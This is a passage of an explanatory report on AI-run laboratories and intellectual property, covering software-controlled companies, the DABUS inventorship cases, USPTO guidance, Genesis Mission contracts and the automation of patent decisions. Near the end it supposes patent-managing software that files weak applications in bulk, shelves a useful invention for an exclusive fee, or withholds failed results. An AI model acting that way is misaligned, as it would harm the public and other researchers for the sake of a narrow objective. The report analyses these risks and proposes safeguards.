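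This claim has some merit, because committees do turn down good proposals, and a biologist with an unfashionable idea may need only $50,000 for a first experiment. VitaDAO has funded more than 30 projects, including a trial of exercise and the drug rapamycin in 40 older adults. A journal had accepted a paper on the trial by early 2026. A company from another VitaDAO project raised $1 million that summer, according to the August newsletter from VitaDAO (2026), although one of the company's own founders led the investment.

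These successes support the idea of a community that funds neglected science, but not the idea of giving that job to an agent, because people chose the projects. The August newsletter didn't mention Aubrai or VitaStem. Choosing projects by popularity also misses some neglected work. A study that promises to double a mouse's remaining life easily appeals to the public, but a better method of measuring the age of mouse cells might be equally neglected and attract no supporters.

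### Can a company have no people in it?

A program can control cryptocurrency without any legal status, because anyone or anything with the right key can authorize a transaction. But only a legal person can rent a laboratory or employ a technician, so the obvious solution is to put the software in charge of a company. This is fairly easy as long as a human owns the company and can replace the software. It is much less clear whether the owner can then withdraw and leave the software running the company.

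Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that the owner can. His article, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, relies on the flexible rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) in the United States. An LLC's owners are its members, and its operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. His method has four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
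2. The person adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act as a particular program decides.
3. The company receives money and any equipment the program needs.
4. The person withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Under a model law that many states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern claims that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. If he is right, the company survives and continues to follow the program. The software could then use the company to hire a cloud laboratory or own patents (provided somebody counted as the inventor).

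Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in 2018 that Bayern had misread the law. Legislators wrote these rules for companies with members. The 90 days make sense as time to find a new member, for example after a sole owner dies, and a judge might well refuse to read them as permission for a company to go without members permanently. An operating agreement is also an odd way to govern a company with no members, since the law defines it as an agreement among the members.

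A founder could avoid leaving an LLC with no members by forming two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then withdrawing from both. Each would have a member on paper, but a court could still disregard the paperwork. No court is known to have upheld either arrangement.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted in 2018 that software could control a company and considered this dangerous. Prison doesn't deter a program, and criminals could use such companies to keep schemes running with nobody to arrest. He also doubted that governments would change the law to prevent this, because they compete for the fees that companies pay to register. The law could respond by requiring a company run by software to hold insurance or a large reserve, since victims of an ordinary company often recover their losses from its assets, not its managers. That would help compensate victims, but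 it would not stop a program from repeating the harm.

Everyday administration is another obstacle. A US company needs a registered agent, a person or business that accepts legal papers on its behalf. Banks ask who controls an account, and somebody has to sign the tax return. A memberless company could pay people for these services, but any of them could quit.

### How the law treats decentralised organisations

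Courts have considered whether the people behind a DAO are liable for it, even though it may have no managers. If several people run a business for profit and don't register it, US law generally treats them as a partnership, in which each partner can be personally liable for the debts. In November 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a claim against Lido DAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, to proceed on this basis, along with claims against three investment firms that allegedly took part in running it.

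A DAO can also lose a lawsuit because no one appears in court to defend it, as happened when the US derivatives regulator sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. In June 2023 a court ordered Ooki DAO to shut down and pay a penalty of about $644,000. The judge treated it as an association that could be sued, even though it had never registered as a legal entity.

Some governments offer a safer legal form. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law that let a DAO register as an LLC managed by its members or by an algorithm. In 2024 the state added a non-profit form for groups of at least 100 members. Both forms are designed for organisations with members, and protect those members from most of the organisation's debts.

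Aubrai's founders planned a more conventional structure. Besides the US company that would own the intellectual property, they proposed a Swiss association to sign contracts and carry out the token holders' decisions. A Swiss association must have members and a committee. This association's rules would require its members to follow the votes, but only within the law. If token holders voted for an illegal experiment, a person would have to refuse to sign the contract.

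## DABUS and who can own an AI's invention

A company run by software could own a patent only by acquiring it from an inventor. Since 2018 Stephen Thaler, a physicist and computer scientist in Missouri, has tried to persuade patent offices that a machine can be an inventor. He applied in 18 jurisdictions to patent two products that he says his AI system DABUS devised without him. No appeal court has accepted DABUS as an inventor. Courts in Germany and Switzerland have let Thaler name himself as the inventor, even though he credits DABUS. Under US law, the products may have no inventor.

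### Two products and one machine

DABUS is a version of what Thaler calls a Creativity Machine. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* describes the basic design, in which one neural network generates ideas and another judges how useful they are. The first product is a food container with a repeating pattern of pits and bulges in its wall, which lets containers lock together and makes them easier to grip. The second is an emergency light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention.

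Thaler filed the first applications in the UK in late 2018. The Artificial Inventor Project, which runs his test cases, reports that the patent office found both products new, non-obvious and useful in its preliminary examination. Thaler then named DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner. He said that he had not built DABUS to solve any particular problem or trained it on special data, and that the machine had recognised the novelty of its own ideas.

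Nobody has tested this account. The British and American patent offices did not challenge it, so the courts in both countries assumed it was true. Their rulings are about what the law would require if a machine had invented something, and are not evidence that DABUS invented anything.

Thaler argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned the machine, just as the owner of a cow owns its calves. Lawyers call this principle accession. He never claimed that DABUS could own a patent.

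Stephen Thaler's DABUS cases raise three separate questions: whether an application can name an AI as the inventor, whether a person can claim what an AI found, and who owns the result.

### Can an application name AI as the inventor?

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that an inventor must be human, because US patent law defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The law also refers to the inventor as "himself or herself" and requires a statement that the inventor believes they made the invention.

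Thaler pointed out that another section offers patents to "whoever" invents something, a word that can include companies. The court replied that this section is still subject to the definition of an inventor. Thaler also argued that patents for AI's inventions would encourage innovation, but the court dismissed this as speculative. In 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that an inventor must be a human being. The European Patent Office reached the same result because the right to a European patent belongs first to the inventor, and a machine can't hold rights.

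Later decisions have followed this pattern. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) ruled that current law allows patents only for inventions made by humans and left any change to the legislature. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal in March 2026 (The Japan News, *AI Can’t Be Listed as Inventor on Patent Applications*, 2026). Canada's patent office refused his application in June 2025, calling AI inventorship a "radical departure" from what the law intended. *AI Inventor Coming To Canada?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Thaler appealed to the Federal Court in December 2025.

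South Africa granted a patent in 2021 that lists DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office checks the paperwork but does not examine whether an invention deserves a patent. The Artificial Inventor Project replies that naming an inventor is part of the paperwork, so the office did accept DABUS. It did in that sense, but it gave no reasoned decision, so the grant is weak support for AI inventorship. A week after the grant, a judge in Australia also accepted DABUS as an inventor and gave reasons, but a larger panel of the same court reversed him in 2022.

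### Can a person claim what AI found?

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that an inventor must be human, but that a person qualifies if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success. The kind and intensity of the contribution are not decisive. Thaler could therefore name himself as the inventor and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The court considered the added words legally irrelevant.

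Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view in June 2025. It found that Thaler could be named as the inventor because he had trained DABUS, supplied data and recognised that the result was an invention. The Swiss patent office had rejected him, reasoning that owning an AI system is not a contribution to what it invents, according to Lenz & Staehelin's *AI cannot be an inventor*.

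In *T 0528/25* (2026), a European Patent Office board reasoned that AI always needs some human input, so it is possible in principle to identify a person who helped cause the invention. The board still ruled against Thaler because his form and attached statement together did not clearly identify an inventor. He had put his own name on the form, but in the statement he wrote that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor under traditional criteria. Three weeks before the hearing he submitted another form with only his name, but the board refused to consider it. Just Patent Law (2026), a blog on European patent decisions, notes that he has already filed a further application.

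In the UK, Thaler's candour counted against him in the same way. The Supreme Court had remarked that the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool". Two days later he filed a form naming himself as the inventor. The High Court of England and Wales rejected it in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025). Under UK law, applicants must name the person they believe to be the inventor, and Thaler had said for years that he believed there was no human inventor.

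The patent office's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the office would have done nothing if Thaler had named himself as the inventor at the start, because it doesn't check whether the named person really invented the product. The European Patent Office doesn't check either, so in practice the human-inventor rule mainly stops applicants who admit that a machine did the work. A laboratory that names an employee as the inventor and doesn't mention its software will probably get past this step, though a competitor could challenge the patent later.

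| Place | Can AI be the inventor? | Can a person claim what AI found? | Thaler's application |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Only a person who conceived it | Refused |
| United Kingdom | No | Possibly, if the person used AI as a tool | Refused twice |
| European Patent Office | No | Yes in principle, with a causal contribution | Refused twice |
| Germany | No | Yes, with a significant influence on the result | Back with the patent office for examination |
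| Switzerland | No | Yes, by contributing and recognising the invention | Examination resumed |
| Japan | No | Not decided in this case | Refused |
| South Africa | The patent names DABUS | Not decided | Granted without full examination |

### Who owns the result?

Ownership of a patent starts with the inventor. It can then pass to somebody else, for example through an employment contract, which is how most companies get their patents. If an invention has no legal inventor, it has no first owner from whom anybody else can acquire the right.

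Accession would have avoided this problem by giving the invention directly to the machine's owner. The UK Supreme Court rejected it for two reasons. First, the Patents Act contains a complete set of rules on who can obtain a patent, and none of them grants one for owning a machine. Second, an invention is not a physical thing like a calf, so accession doesn't apply. The second reason is more open to argument, because the Artificial Inventor Project's examples of accession include intangible property such as a business's goodwill, but the first would defeat Thaler's claim on its own.

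In Germany, Thaler can seek the patent because the law accepts him as the inventor. A patent can therefore belong to someone other than the AI's owner. If a chemist at a drug company qualifies as the inventor of something found with a rented language model, the patent normally goes to the company, unless the rental contract provides otherwise.

If nobody qualifies, nobody can get a valid patent. Anyone may use the invention once it is public, unless another patent covers it. An IP token tied to such a project would carry no patent rights, whatever its price.

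### The US test of conception

Under US law, an inventor is a person who conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and complete idea of it in their mind. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) sets out the test for conception from earlier court decisions. The person must have a particular solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan", and the idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation.

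The inventor doesn't have to know that the idea will work. The leading case, from 1994, concerned AZT, the first approved drug for HIV. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had drafted a patent application for using AZT against the virus before researchers at the National Institutes of Health reported that the drug worked in human cells. For five of the six patents in dispute, the Federal Circuit held that the company's scientists had already conceived the invention and that the tests only confirmed that it worked.

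Sometimes, though, an invention can't be conceived until an experiment has been done. In 1991 the same court held that scientists conceived a particular gene only once they had isolated it and could tell it apart from others. Planning to look for it was not enough. In a self-driving laboratory, software may have chosen and run the experiment that supplies this knowledge, so it is unclear whose conception the experiment completes.

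### The guidance of 2024 and 2025

The USPTO has given its examiners two different answers about AI. In February 2024 it adapted a test for deciding whether several people are joint inventors, known as the Pannu factors after a 1998 case. To qualify, a person must contribute significantly to the invention, the contribution must be substantial compared with the whole, and it must go beyond explaining what is already known. Under the 2024 guidance, at least one person had to meet this standard for every claim in a patent. (A claim is a numbered statement of exactly what the patent covers.)

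In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance completely. It reasoned that the Pannu factors compare people with one another, so they cannot apply when one person works with a machine. Examiners must now ask whether that person conceived the invention, as they would if no AI had been involved.

| | February 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One person working with AI | The person must contribute significantly to every claim | The person must conceive the invention |
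| Several people working with AI | Pannu factors | Pannu factors |
| Giving AI a problem to solve | Not enough, though a detailed prompt aimed at a particular solution might be | No specific rule, but a general goal is not conception |
| Recognising that AI's answer is an invention | Not necessarily enough | No specific rule |
| Building or training the AI | Could count if done to solve a specific problem | No specific rule |
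| Owning or overseeing the AI | Not enough | No specific rule |

Lawyers disagree about how much the new guidance changes. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, call it a "point of emphasis". They argue that the case law is the same and that the office simply wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it a "significant policy shift".

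Suppose a chemist thinks of half of a new coating and AI supplies the other half. In 2024 the chemist's half could have been a significant enough contribution to qualify the chemist as an inventor. The rule in force since 2025 may be more generous, even though it requires the chemist to have a complete idea of the whole coating. The new guidance compares AI to laboratory equipment and databases, and allows it to "generate ideas" for a human inventor. If AI's half counts like something the chemist read in a book, the chemist can combine the two halves and have the complete idea.

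The USPTO describes AI systems as tools used by the human inventor who conceived the invention. This assumes that such a person exists, which isn't true when AI supplies the whole solution. The guidance doesn't explain what examiners should do in that situation. In most cases they will never find out that no human conceived the invention, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors.

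The question is more likely to come up in court, where the guidance isn't binding. If a US patent names the wrong inventor, its owner can usually save it by correcting the name, but this doesn't work if no human qualifies as the inventor.

Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) therefore advises companies to document what people contributed. In a self-driving laboratory, the records could also hurt the company. The software's log may show the exact minute it proposed a compound, and a competitor would check whether a person had thought of it earlier.

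### One laboratory in three versions

Suppose a chemist works in a company's self-driving laboratory, which finds an additive that protects magnesium from corrosion.

In one version, the chemist studies related molecules, decides that a particular one should work and writes down its structure and use. The AI chooses the doses and temperatures, and the robots' tests confirm that it works. She is the inventor in the US and almost certainly everywhere else, because the software only tested her idea, as the government researchers did with AZT.

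A competitor could still argue that her idea was incomplete if nobody knew how to make the compound and the robots needed months to find a way. If the company also claims a mixture of the compound with a second ingredient that only the AI suggested, it is uncertain whether she conceived that mixture. That would not affect her position on the compound itself, because each claim needs its own inventor.

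Now suppose the chemist picks only the goal. She asks for a cheap, non-toxic compound that reduces corrosion by 90%. The AI chooses one from two million candidates, the robots test it, and she reads in a report that it works. On the most natural reading of the US test, this invention has no human inventor, because she had only a goal in mind beforehand.

Lawyers disagree most about this case. The argument for the chemist is that a complete idea of the invention first formed in a human mind when she read and understood the report. If the AI is only a tool, nobody else has a better claim. People who make something useful by accident can also become its inventors by recognising what they have made.

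The argument against her is that she learned about an invention by reading a finished solution and did not make one herself. If a human colleague had handed her the same report, the colleague would be the inventor, and replacing the colleague with software adds nothing to what she did. This argument fits the legal test better, though no US court has decided such a case. Her claim would be much stronger if she had restricted the search to a promising family of molecules or altered the compound after seeing the results.

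GPT-5's work at Ginkgo was partly like this, since people chose the goal and the model designed the mixtures. R&D World reports that nobody filed a patent.

In Germany the chemist would probably qualify, because she set the goal and recognised the result. Her position in Switzerland is a little less certain, because the court there also relied on Thaler having trained DABUS and supplied data. In the UK, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that nobody has tested how much human involvement is enough.

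In the last version, the company tells the AI only to make good use of the equipment. The AI identifies magnesium corrosion as a problem worth solving, finds a compound and tests it before anyone at the company knows about the project. In the US there is no human inventor unless a court accepts that recognising the result is enough, and that argument is weaker here because no human posed the problem.

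Germany and Switzerland may still allow a person to be the inventor. Thaler's account of DABUS was much like this version, in that nobody assigned the machine a problem and it spotted the novelty itself. He succeeded in both countries, but he had built, trained, owned and used DABUS himself. In a modern laboratory, one company may train the model, another may own the robots, a third may pay for the work and an employee may read the report. People at any of these companies could qualify under a test based on who helped cause the invention, and none of the DABUS decisions explains how to choose among them.

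A company could therefore have a legitimate inventor for its German patent but not for its American one. The US patent office lets an application keep the earlier filing date of a foreign application only if the two share a human inventor. The chemist would have to declare in the US that she believed she was the inventor, and a knowingly false declaration can be a crime.

Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that anyone valuing a patent should treat this uncertainty as a separate risk and adjust the price. If a patent would be worth $10 million when valid and there is a 30% chance that a court would find no human inventor, it is worth about $7 million on average, before other risks.

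### Should anyone be able to patent an invention with no human inventor?

Thaler's supporters argue that patents would encourage people to build and use inventive machines. Canada's patent office holds that the patent system exists to reward human ingenuity, and software doesn't need a reward. This is a poor answer to Thaler's argument, because the incentive is meant for the people who pay for the software.

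A better objection is that a patent may be a much larger reward than is needed to encourage the research. If a laboratory spends $50,000 on finding an additive that is ready to sell, a 20-year patent seems excessive. Drugs are different because, as the Artificial Inventor Project stresses, clinical trials cost far more than finding the compound. Whether a person or a machine found the compound, few investors would fund $200 million of trials if competitors could copy the drug as soon as regulators approved it. Patents are not the only solution, however. US regulators already protect a drug with a new active ingredient from most copies for five years, even if it has no patent.

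The likely alternative to a patent is secrecy. To get a patent, an applicant has to publish how the invention works, and others can use it freely when the patent expires. A trade secret can last indefinitely and doesn't require a named inventor. Thaler's side argues that refusing to patent AI inventions will push companies to hide them.

The secrecy argument is strongest for manufacturing processes, which many self-driving laboratories are built to improve. A company can easily hide a furnace schedule or the recipe for a cell-free mixture that it uses only in its own factory, but anyone who buys a food container can see its shape, and a competitor can analyse a new compound once it is on sale. Keeping manufacturing processes secret would also slow down other laboratories, because they couldn't learn from the results.

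Critics also worry about who would benefit. Maling (2023), in *End of the line*, asks whether the patent system should reward whoever has the most computing power. A company with enough robots and software could claim thousands of compounds in a field and charge everyone else for using them. Filing fees would discourage some of this. The existing rule against patenting obvious inventions would too, if courts treated any solution that a competent AI user could find as obvious. But the rule would then also block patents for people who had found the same solution without AI.

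Refusing to protect AI inventions gives companies a reason to conceal what their AI did. Thaler warned the Japanese court that applicants would falsely name a human inventor and that nobody would have standing to challenge their patents on that ground. The court accepted that current law has such problems but considered them a matter for legislators.

It also suggested that legislators consider whether patents for AI's inventions should carry the same rights as ordinary ones. They could, for example, create a right that lasts ten years instead of 20 and requires the owner to disclose the AI's role. This would fund some research while giving less to the owners of the largest machines. The shorter right would attract few honest applicants, though, as long as a company could name an employee as the inventor, leave out the AI's role and get the full 20 years.

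## Managing patents and licences without people

On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up research with AI. His order calls for robotic laboratories in which AI directs the experiments, and for rules on who owns and licenses the results. The Department of Energy, which runs the programme, has since published contracts that cover patents in detail, but still rely on people to report inventions, sign certificates and approve some licences. Renewal is the easiest of the main patent management decisions to hand to software.

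### What the Genesis Mission asked for

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gave the Secretary of Energy 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review which national laboratories and other federal facilities could carry out AI-directed experiments and manufacturing. The order did not require the Secretary to publish the review, and there is no known public version.

The order also called for "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of the mission's intellectual property, including "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments". It set no deadline for these policies.

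Funding has moved faster. On the day the review was due, the Department of Energy announced 278 awards. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The total had reached 297 projects by October, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation will spend more than $400 million on 20 test beds for related experiments. Slides from the SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee (2026), which advises the department, describe a more modest aim of supporting "semi-autonomous laboratories".

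The closest thing to a policy for managing patents and licences without people is a set of contract templates, the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). Funding recipients can keep the patents, and the government gets a permanent free licence to use the inventions. The department adapted its main patent clause from the standard one for federally funded research. The changes it lists concern subcontracting, terminology and manufacturing in the United States, and none of them covers inventions made by AI.

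The templates cover data and software in more detail. Partners must agree who has the rights in "AI artifacts", which include datasets, models, prompts and outputs. Owning an output that describes a new alloy does not mean owning a patent on the alloy.

An ordinary patent clause leaves some gaps when applied to a self-driving laboratory. The funding recipient must report an invention within two months after "the inventor discloses it in writing" to the staff who handle patents. If the only record is in a software log, no inventor has disclosed anything and the two months may never start. The clause also covers only inventions that are or may be patentable, so it might not apply to an invention without a human inventor.

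In joint projects, it can be unclear which partner generated an invention. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists a project on the autonomous study of semiconductors with Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI-run laboratories. Under the department's template for such partnerships, each partner's contract governs the inventions that partner generates. If a company's software chose an experiment and a national laboratory's robots ran it, both could claim to have generated the result, so the partners would do better to settle the question before the experiment.

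### Six decisions

A laboratory has to make six kinds of decision about its intellectual property. Software can help with all of them, but the legal formalities and the quality of the feedback vary widely between them.

| Decision | What software can do | Feedback it could learn from | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an invention | Compare results with earlier patents and papers | Examiners' findings on what is new | An inventor whom the law recognises |
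| Choosing a patent, secrecy or publication | Estimate how easily rivals could copy the invention | Rivals' later products and patents | A decision about what the laboratory is for |
| Filing | Draft the application and replies to examiners | Grants, refusals and later challenges | Signatures |
| Renewing | Forecast income and pay the fee | Each year's income | Permission to spend, usually given in advance |
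| Licensing | Find customers, draft terms and accept standard offers | Signed licences and royalties | Authority to bind the owner, and sometimes government approval |
| Enforcing | Compare rivals' products with the patent | Settlements and judgments | A lawyer to sign and argue the case |

Noticing inventions seems easy to automate because software, unlike a scientist, can check every result. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 results are inventions, and that software flags 95% of the inventions and 2% of everything else. A patent lawyer would then have about 209 flagged results to read, of which nine or ten would be inventions.

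Inventions that the software misses are much harder to learn from. If one invention were left among the 9,791 unflagged results, an expert who checked 500 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it. The company would learn more by testing the software on old laboratory records known to contain inventions.

The company gets even poorer feedback on its choice between a patent, secrecy and publication, because it sees only the results of the option it chose. If it keeps a process secret and a rival discovers it two years later, a patent might have been better, but applying for one would also have revealed the process to the rival. Publication can stop anyone else from patenting the same thing.

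In the United States, an inventor generally has one year after publishing to apply for a patent, while in Europe publication usually destroys the right at once. A robot that automatically uploads each night's results to a public database could therefore forfeit European patent rights before the laboratory has decided whether to apply.

In Genesis projects, people partly decide before the first experiment whether data will be open or protected. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), which contains the Genesis mission's terms for a national laboratory in Illinois, requires an open-data clause for open research. Other projects can normally keep their data protected for up to five years.

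### Who signs a patent application

AI tools already draft patent applications, and the US patent office uses AI in its searches. In October 2025 it began a trial of sending applicants an AI-generated list of up to ten relevant earlier documents before an examiner starts work. Applicants can use the list to narrow their claims or abandon the application early.

US patent filing rules require a person to enter their own signature. The patent office confirmed in April 2024 guidance that an AI system cannot sign documents or hold an account in the filing system. Each inventor normally signs a declaration, and a company must have a registered patent practitioner to represent it. A practitioner who presents a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents.

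A signature is a useful check only if the person signing reads the document. If a practitioner needs two hours to review each application, 1,000 applications take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Someone who signs 1,000 in a week has met the signing requirement without properly reviewing the applications.

Before the Department of Energy pays for completed work, the recipient must list its inventions in a signed certificate. Under some of the sample agreements, an authorised representative must also certify that the project's AI model does not infringe anyone else's patents. Software could search for conflicting patents, but no search can find them all, so somebody has to decide how much checking is enough.

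Software that files patents gets feedback that is slow and can mislead. Examiners often take a year or more to respond, and narrow claims are easier to get than broad ones, so software that learned only from the share of applications granted would write claims so narrow that competitors could easily avoid them.

### When to renew a patent

A patent lapses if its owner stops paying to keep it in force. Most countries charge a fee every year. The United States charges three times. Under the fees that took effect in January 2025, a large company pays $2,150 at 3.5 years after the grant, $4,040 at 7.5 years and $8,280 at 11.5 years.

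The economist Ariel Pakes published a model of this decision in 1986. An owner should renew for another year if:

r + V > f

Here r is the income the owner would be expected to lose during the year without the patent, V is the expected value of being able to renew again at the end of the year, and f is the fee. If customers would buy the same quantity at the same price without the patent, r is zero, even if the product sells well.

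Suppose a company's patent on an additive that protects magnesium from corrosion has three years left. A car maker is testing the additive and will decide before next year's renewal fee is due. There is a 20% chance that the car maker will adopt it.

| | This year | Next year | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $3,000 | $3,500 | $4,000 |
| Extra income if the car maker adopts the additive | $1,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
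| Extra income if it doesn't | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The calculation works backwards from the last year. If the car maker adopts the additive, the patent is worth $26,000 in the final year after the fee. At the start of the previous year it is worth $30,000 + $26,000 − $3,500, or $52,500. If the car maker says no, the company lets the patent lapse and the value is zero. Ignoring interest, V is therefore 20% of $52,500, or $10,500.

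With V included, renewing the patent is worth $11,500, or $8,500 after the $3,000 fee. A company that looked only at the coming year's income of $1,000 would drop the patent. Renewing is worthwhile as long as the chance of adoption is above about 4%.

Much of this value comes from the company's freedom to stop paying the fees. If it had to commit now to all three, it would expect $13,000 in income and pay $10,500, a gain of only $2,500.

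Software that handled many such patents could check its forecasts against the results. If it gave 200 patents a 20% chance of adoption and only ten were adopted, the true rate would be closer to 5%, and the software could lower its later forecasts. At 5%, the company would still renew this patent, but its expected gain would fall to $625. The renewal system would be self-optimising in the limited sense that it adjusted its own forecasts.

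The software would learn less about the patents it dropped, because nobody would see what they could have earned. To find out, the company could renew a random few of the patents it would otherwise drop, just as a funder can learn from awarding some grants by lottery. Each renewal would cost a few thousand dollars, which is cheap for a company with hundreds of patents.

Renewing a patent is also legally simple. In the United States, anyone can pay the renewal fee for the owner without filing proof of authority, and specialist companies already handle large numbers of these payments. Deciding whether to renew requires no negotiation, and the fee is known in advance.

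Dropping a valuable patent by mistake is worse than renewing a worthless one, because the renewal wastes only one fee and the loss may be permanent. US owners can pay up to six months late with a surcharge. After that, they can restore the patent only if the whole delay was unintentional, which would be hard to claim if their software had decided not to pay. A sensible company would let software renew patents by itself but have a person approve any decision to drop one.

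Genesis contracts include a similar safeguard. The recipient must tell the department at least 60 days before the deadline if it plans not to pay, and the department can then take over the patent. Software would therefore have to decide earlier, with less information.

### Why licensing and lawsuits are harder

A licence depends on another party, whose plans and finances the owner can't fully see. If a customer accepts a price of $50,000, the software gets no information about whether the customer would have paid $80,000, and if the customer refuses, it may not get a reason. An exclusive licence can also tie up an invention for years, so a mistake does much more damage than one wasted renewal fee.

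A licensing program could test different prices for a standard, non-exclusive licence that hundreds of customers might buy, but it can't safely experiment with the conditions attached to public money. Under the Department of Energy's main patent clause, products based on an invention must be manufactured substantially in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise. If the laboratory breaches this condition, even through one badly chosen licence, the department can demand the rights to every invention made under the agreement, without compensation.

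The proprietary terms in the Fermilab contract also require partners, for two years after a project ends, to get the government's written approval before licensing their inventions to a company under foreign ownership or control. They can give a free licence to the whole public without approval, but they need it to sell a licence to a Canadian-owned company. Software could check a customer's registered owners, but the government would still have to approve the licence.

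Software has even less to learn from when it comes to lawsuits, because most patents never reach court, cases can take years, and the parties often settle on confidential terms. A US company also has to appear in federal court through a lawyer, who signs the complaint. Software can help find possible infringement, and a self-driving laboratory could analyse a competitor's compound. But the competitor may respond by challenging the patent's validity, so a company that sues over $100,000 in royalties can lose a patent worth millions. Whether to take that risk depends on facts missing from the records of earlier cases, such as whether the competitor is also an important customer.

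### Agents that license to one another

Some developers want AI agents to trade intellectual property without people in between. Agent TCP/IP is a protocol for this on Story, a blockchain designed for registering and licensing intellectual property. For example, one agent asks another for a dataset. The second agent offers terms, which the two can negotiate. Once they agree, a program records the licence on the blockchain and the owner's agent delivers the data.

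The proposal includes a written legal contract alongside the code, and its designers present this contract as a way to give agents legal personhood. A private contract can't do that, but agents may not need personhood to sell licences. Under a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviews its terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. An agent with permission to sell licences could therefore make sales that its owner would have to honour.

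The method suits data better than patents. A buyer can inspect a sample of a dataset and receive the rest immediately. A patent licence is mainly a promise that the owner won't sue, so the buyer needs to know that the seller owns the patent, that it is valid and that nobody else's patent covers the same product. Recording a licence on a blockchain proves none of this, just as Aubrai's IP tokens could not establish who owned the research behind them.

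People have used Story mostly for creative work and data. The Block's *Story becomes DATA Foundation, shifts focus to AI training data* (2026) reports that one project brought more than three million artists to the network and another registered music rights from performers including Justin Bieber and BTS. In June 2026 Story changed its name to DATA Foundation and turned to AI training data. People supply voice recordings, videos and images through apps, and the main customers are AI companies. No agents are known to have licensed a laboratory's patents to one another on the network.

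The sums on the blockchain were also tiny. In February 2026 cryptonewz (2026) put the network's revenue at less than $100 a day, while the market valued its token at about $500 million. Co-founder SY Lee told CoinDesk (2026) that this revenue was a misleading measure because the business depended on licences agreed off the blockchain. That is a reasonable defence of the company, but it doesn't help the case for agent-to-agent licensing, because those sales don't show that agents are using the blockchain to trade.

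### What a narrow objective can do

Software that manages patents needs an objective, and the easiest ones to measure, such as the number of patents, are bad ones. Local governments in China used to pay people for filing applications, which rewarded quantity over quality. In 2021 the national patent office told them to stop paying for applications and to phase out subsidies for granted patents by 2025. People responded to that incentive, and software could respond much faster.

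Income is a better measure than the number of patents, but bulk filing can still be profitable. Suppose each weak application has a 2% chance of leading to a patent that a competitor will pay $200,000 to avoid fighting over. The expected income per application is $4,000, so filing loses money if each one costs $15,000 in fees and lawyers' time. If AI reduces the cost to $3,000, a company that files 1,000 applications can expect a profit of $1 million without inventing anything useful.

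Patent law offers some protection because an application must explain how to make and use the invention. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that a patent on a whole class of antibodies must enable others to make all of them. A list of computer-generated compounds would often fail this test, but examiners still have to read the list, and competitors may have to pay to challenge anything the examiners miss. A company can avoid the problem by capping the number of applications and having a person explain what each one is for.

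Software told to maximise income can also keep a useful invention off the market. Suppose five manufacturers would each pay $120,000 for the magnesium additive, while a sixth, which sells an older, inferior coating, would pay $1 million for exclusive rights in order to shelve the additive. The software would accept the $1 million rather than the $600,000 from the other five.

If the owner of a federally funded invention doesn't take effective steps to put it to use, the funding agency can require the owner to license it to somebody else. Lawyers call this power march-in rights. It is a weak deterrent, because agencies turned down every request to use it in the four decades after Congress created it in 1980. A company could write a stronger condition into the licence, so that exclusive rights end if the additive isn't on sale within three years.

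Withheld results are harder to detect. A laboratory might find that 500 promising additives don't work and keep this secret so that its competitors waste money on the same compounds. This could raise its profits, but it would slow research as a whole. The Genesis terms only partly prevent this. In projects with protected data, recipients can't withhold the summary of their final report or general results that demonstrate breakthroughs and progress towards targets. These exceptions mostly cover successes, so the details of failed experiments can stay protected for up to five years.

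The open-data route is better in this respect, because the partners agree to release their data under an open licence once it is final. The template sets no date for this release, so a laboratory that wanted to delay could keep revising its data. A fixed deadline, such as six months after each experiment, would leave time to file a patent application and would stop the software from deciding whether to withhold results.

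## Who authorises experiments and who answers for harm

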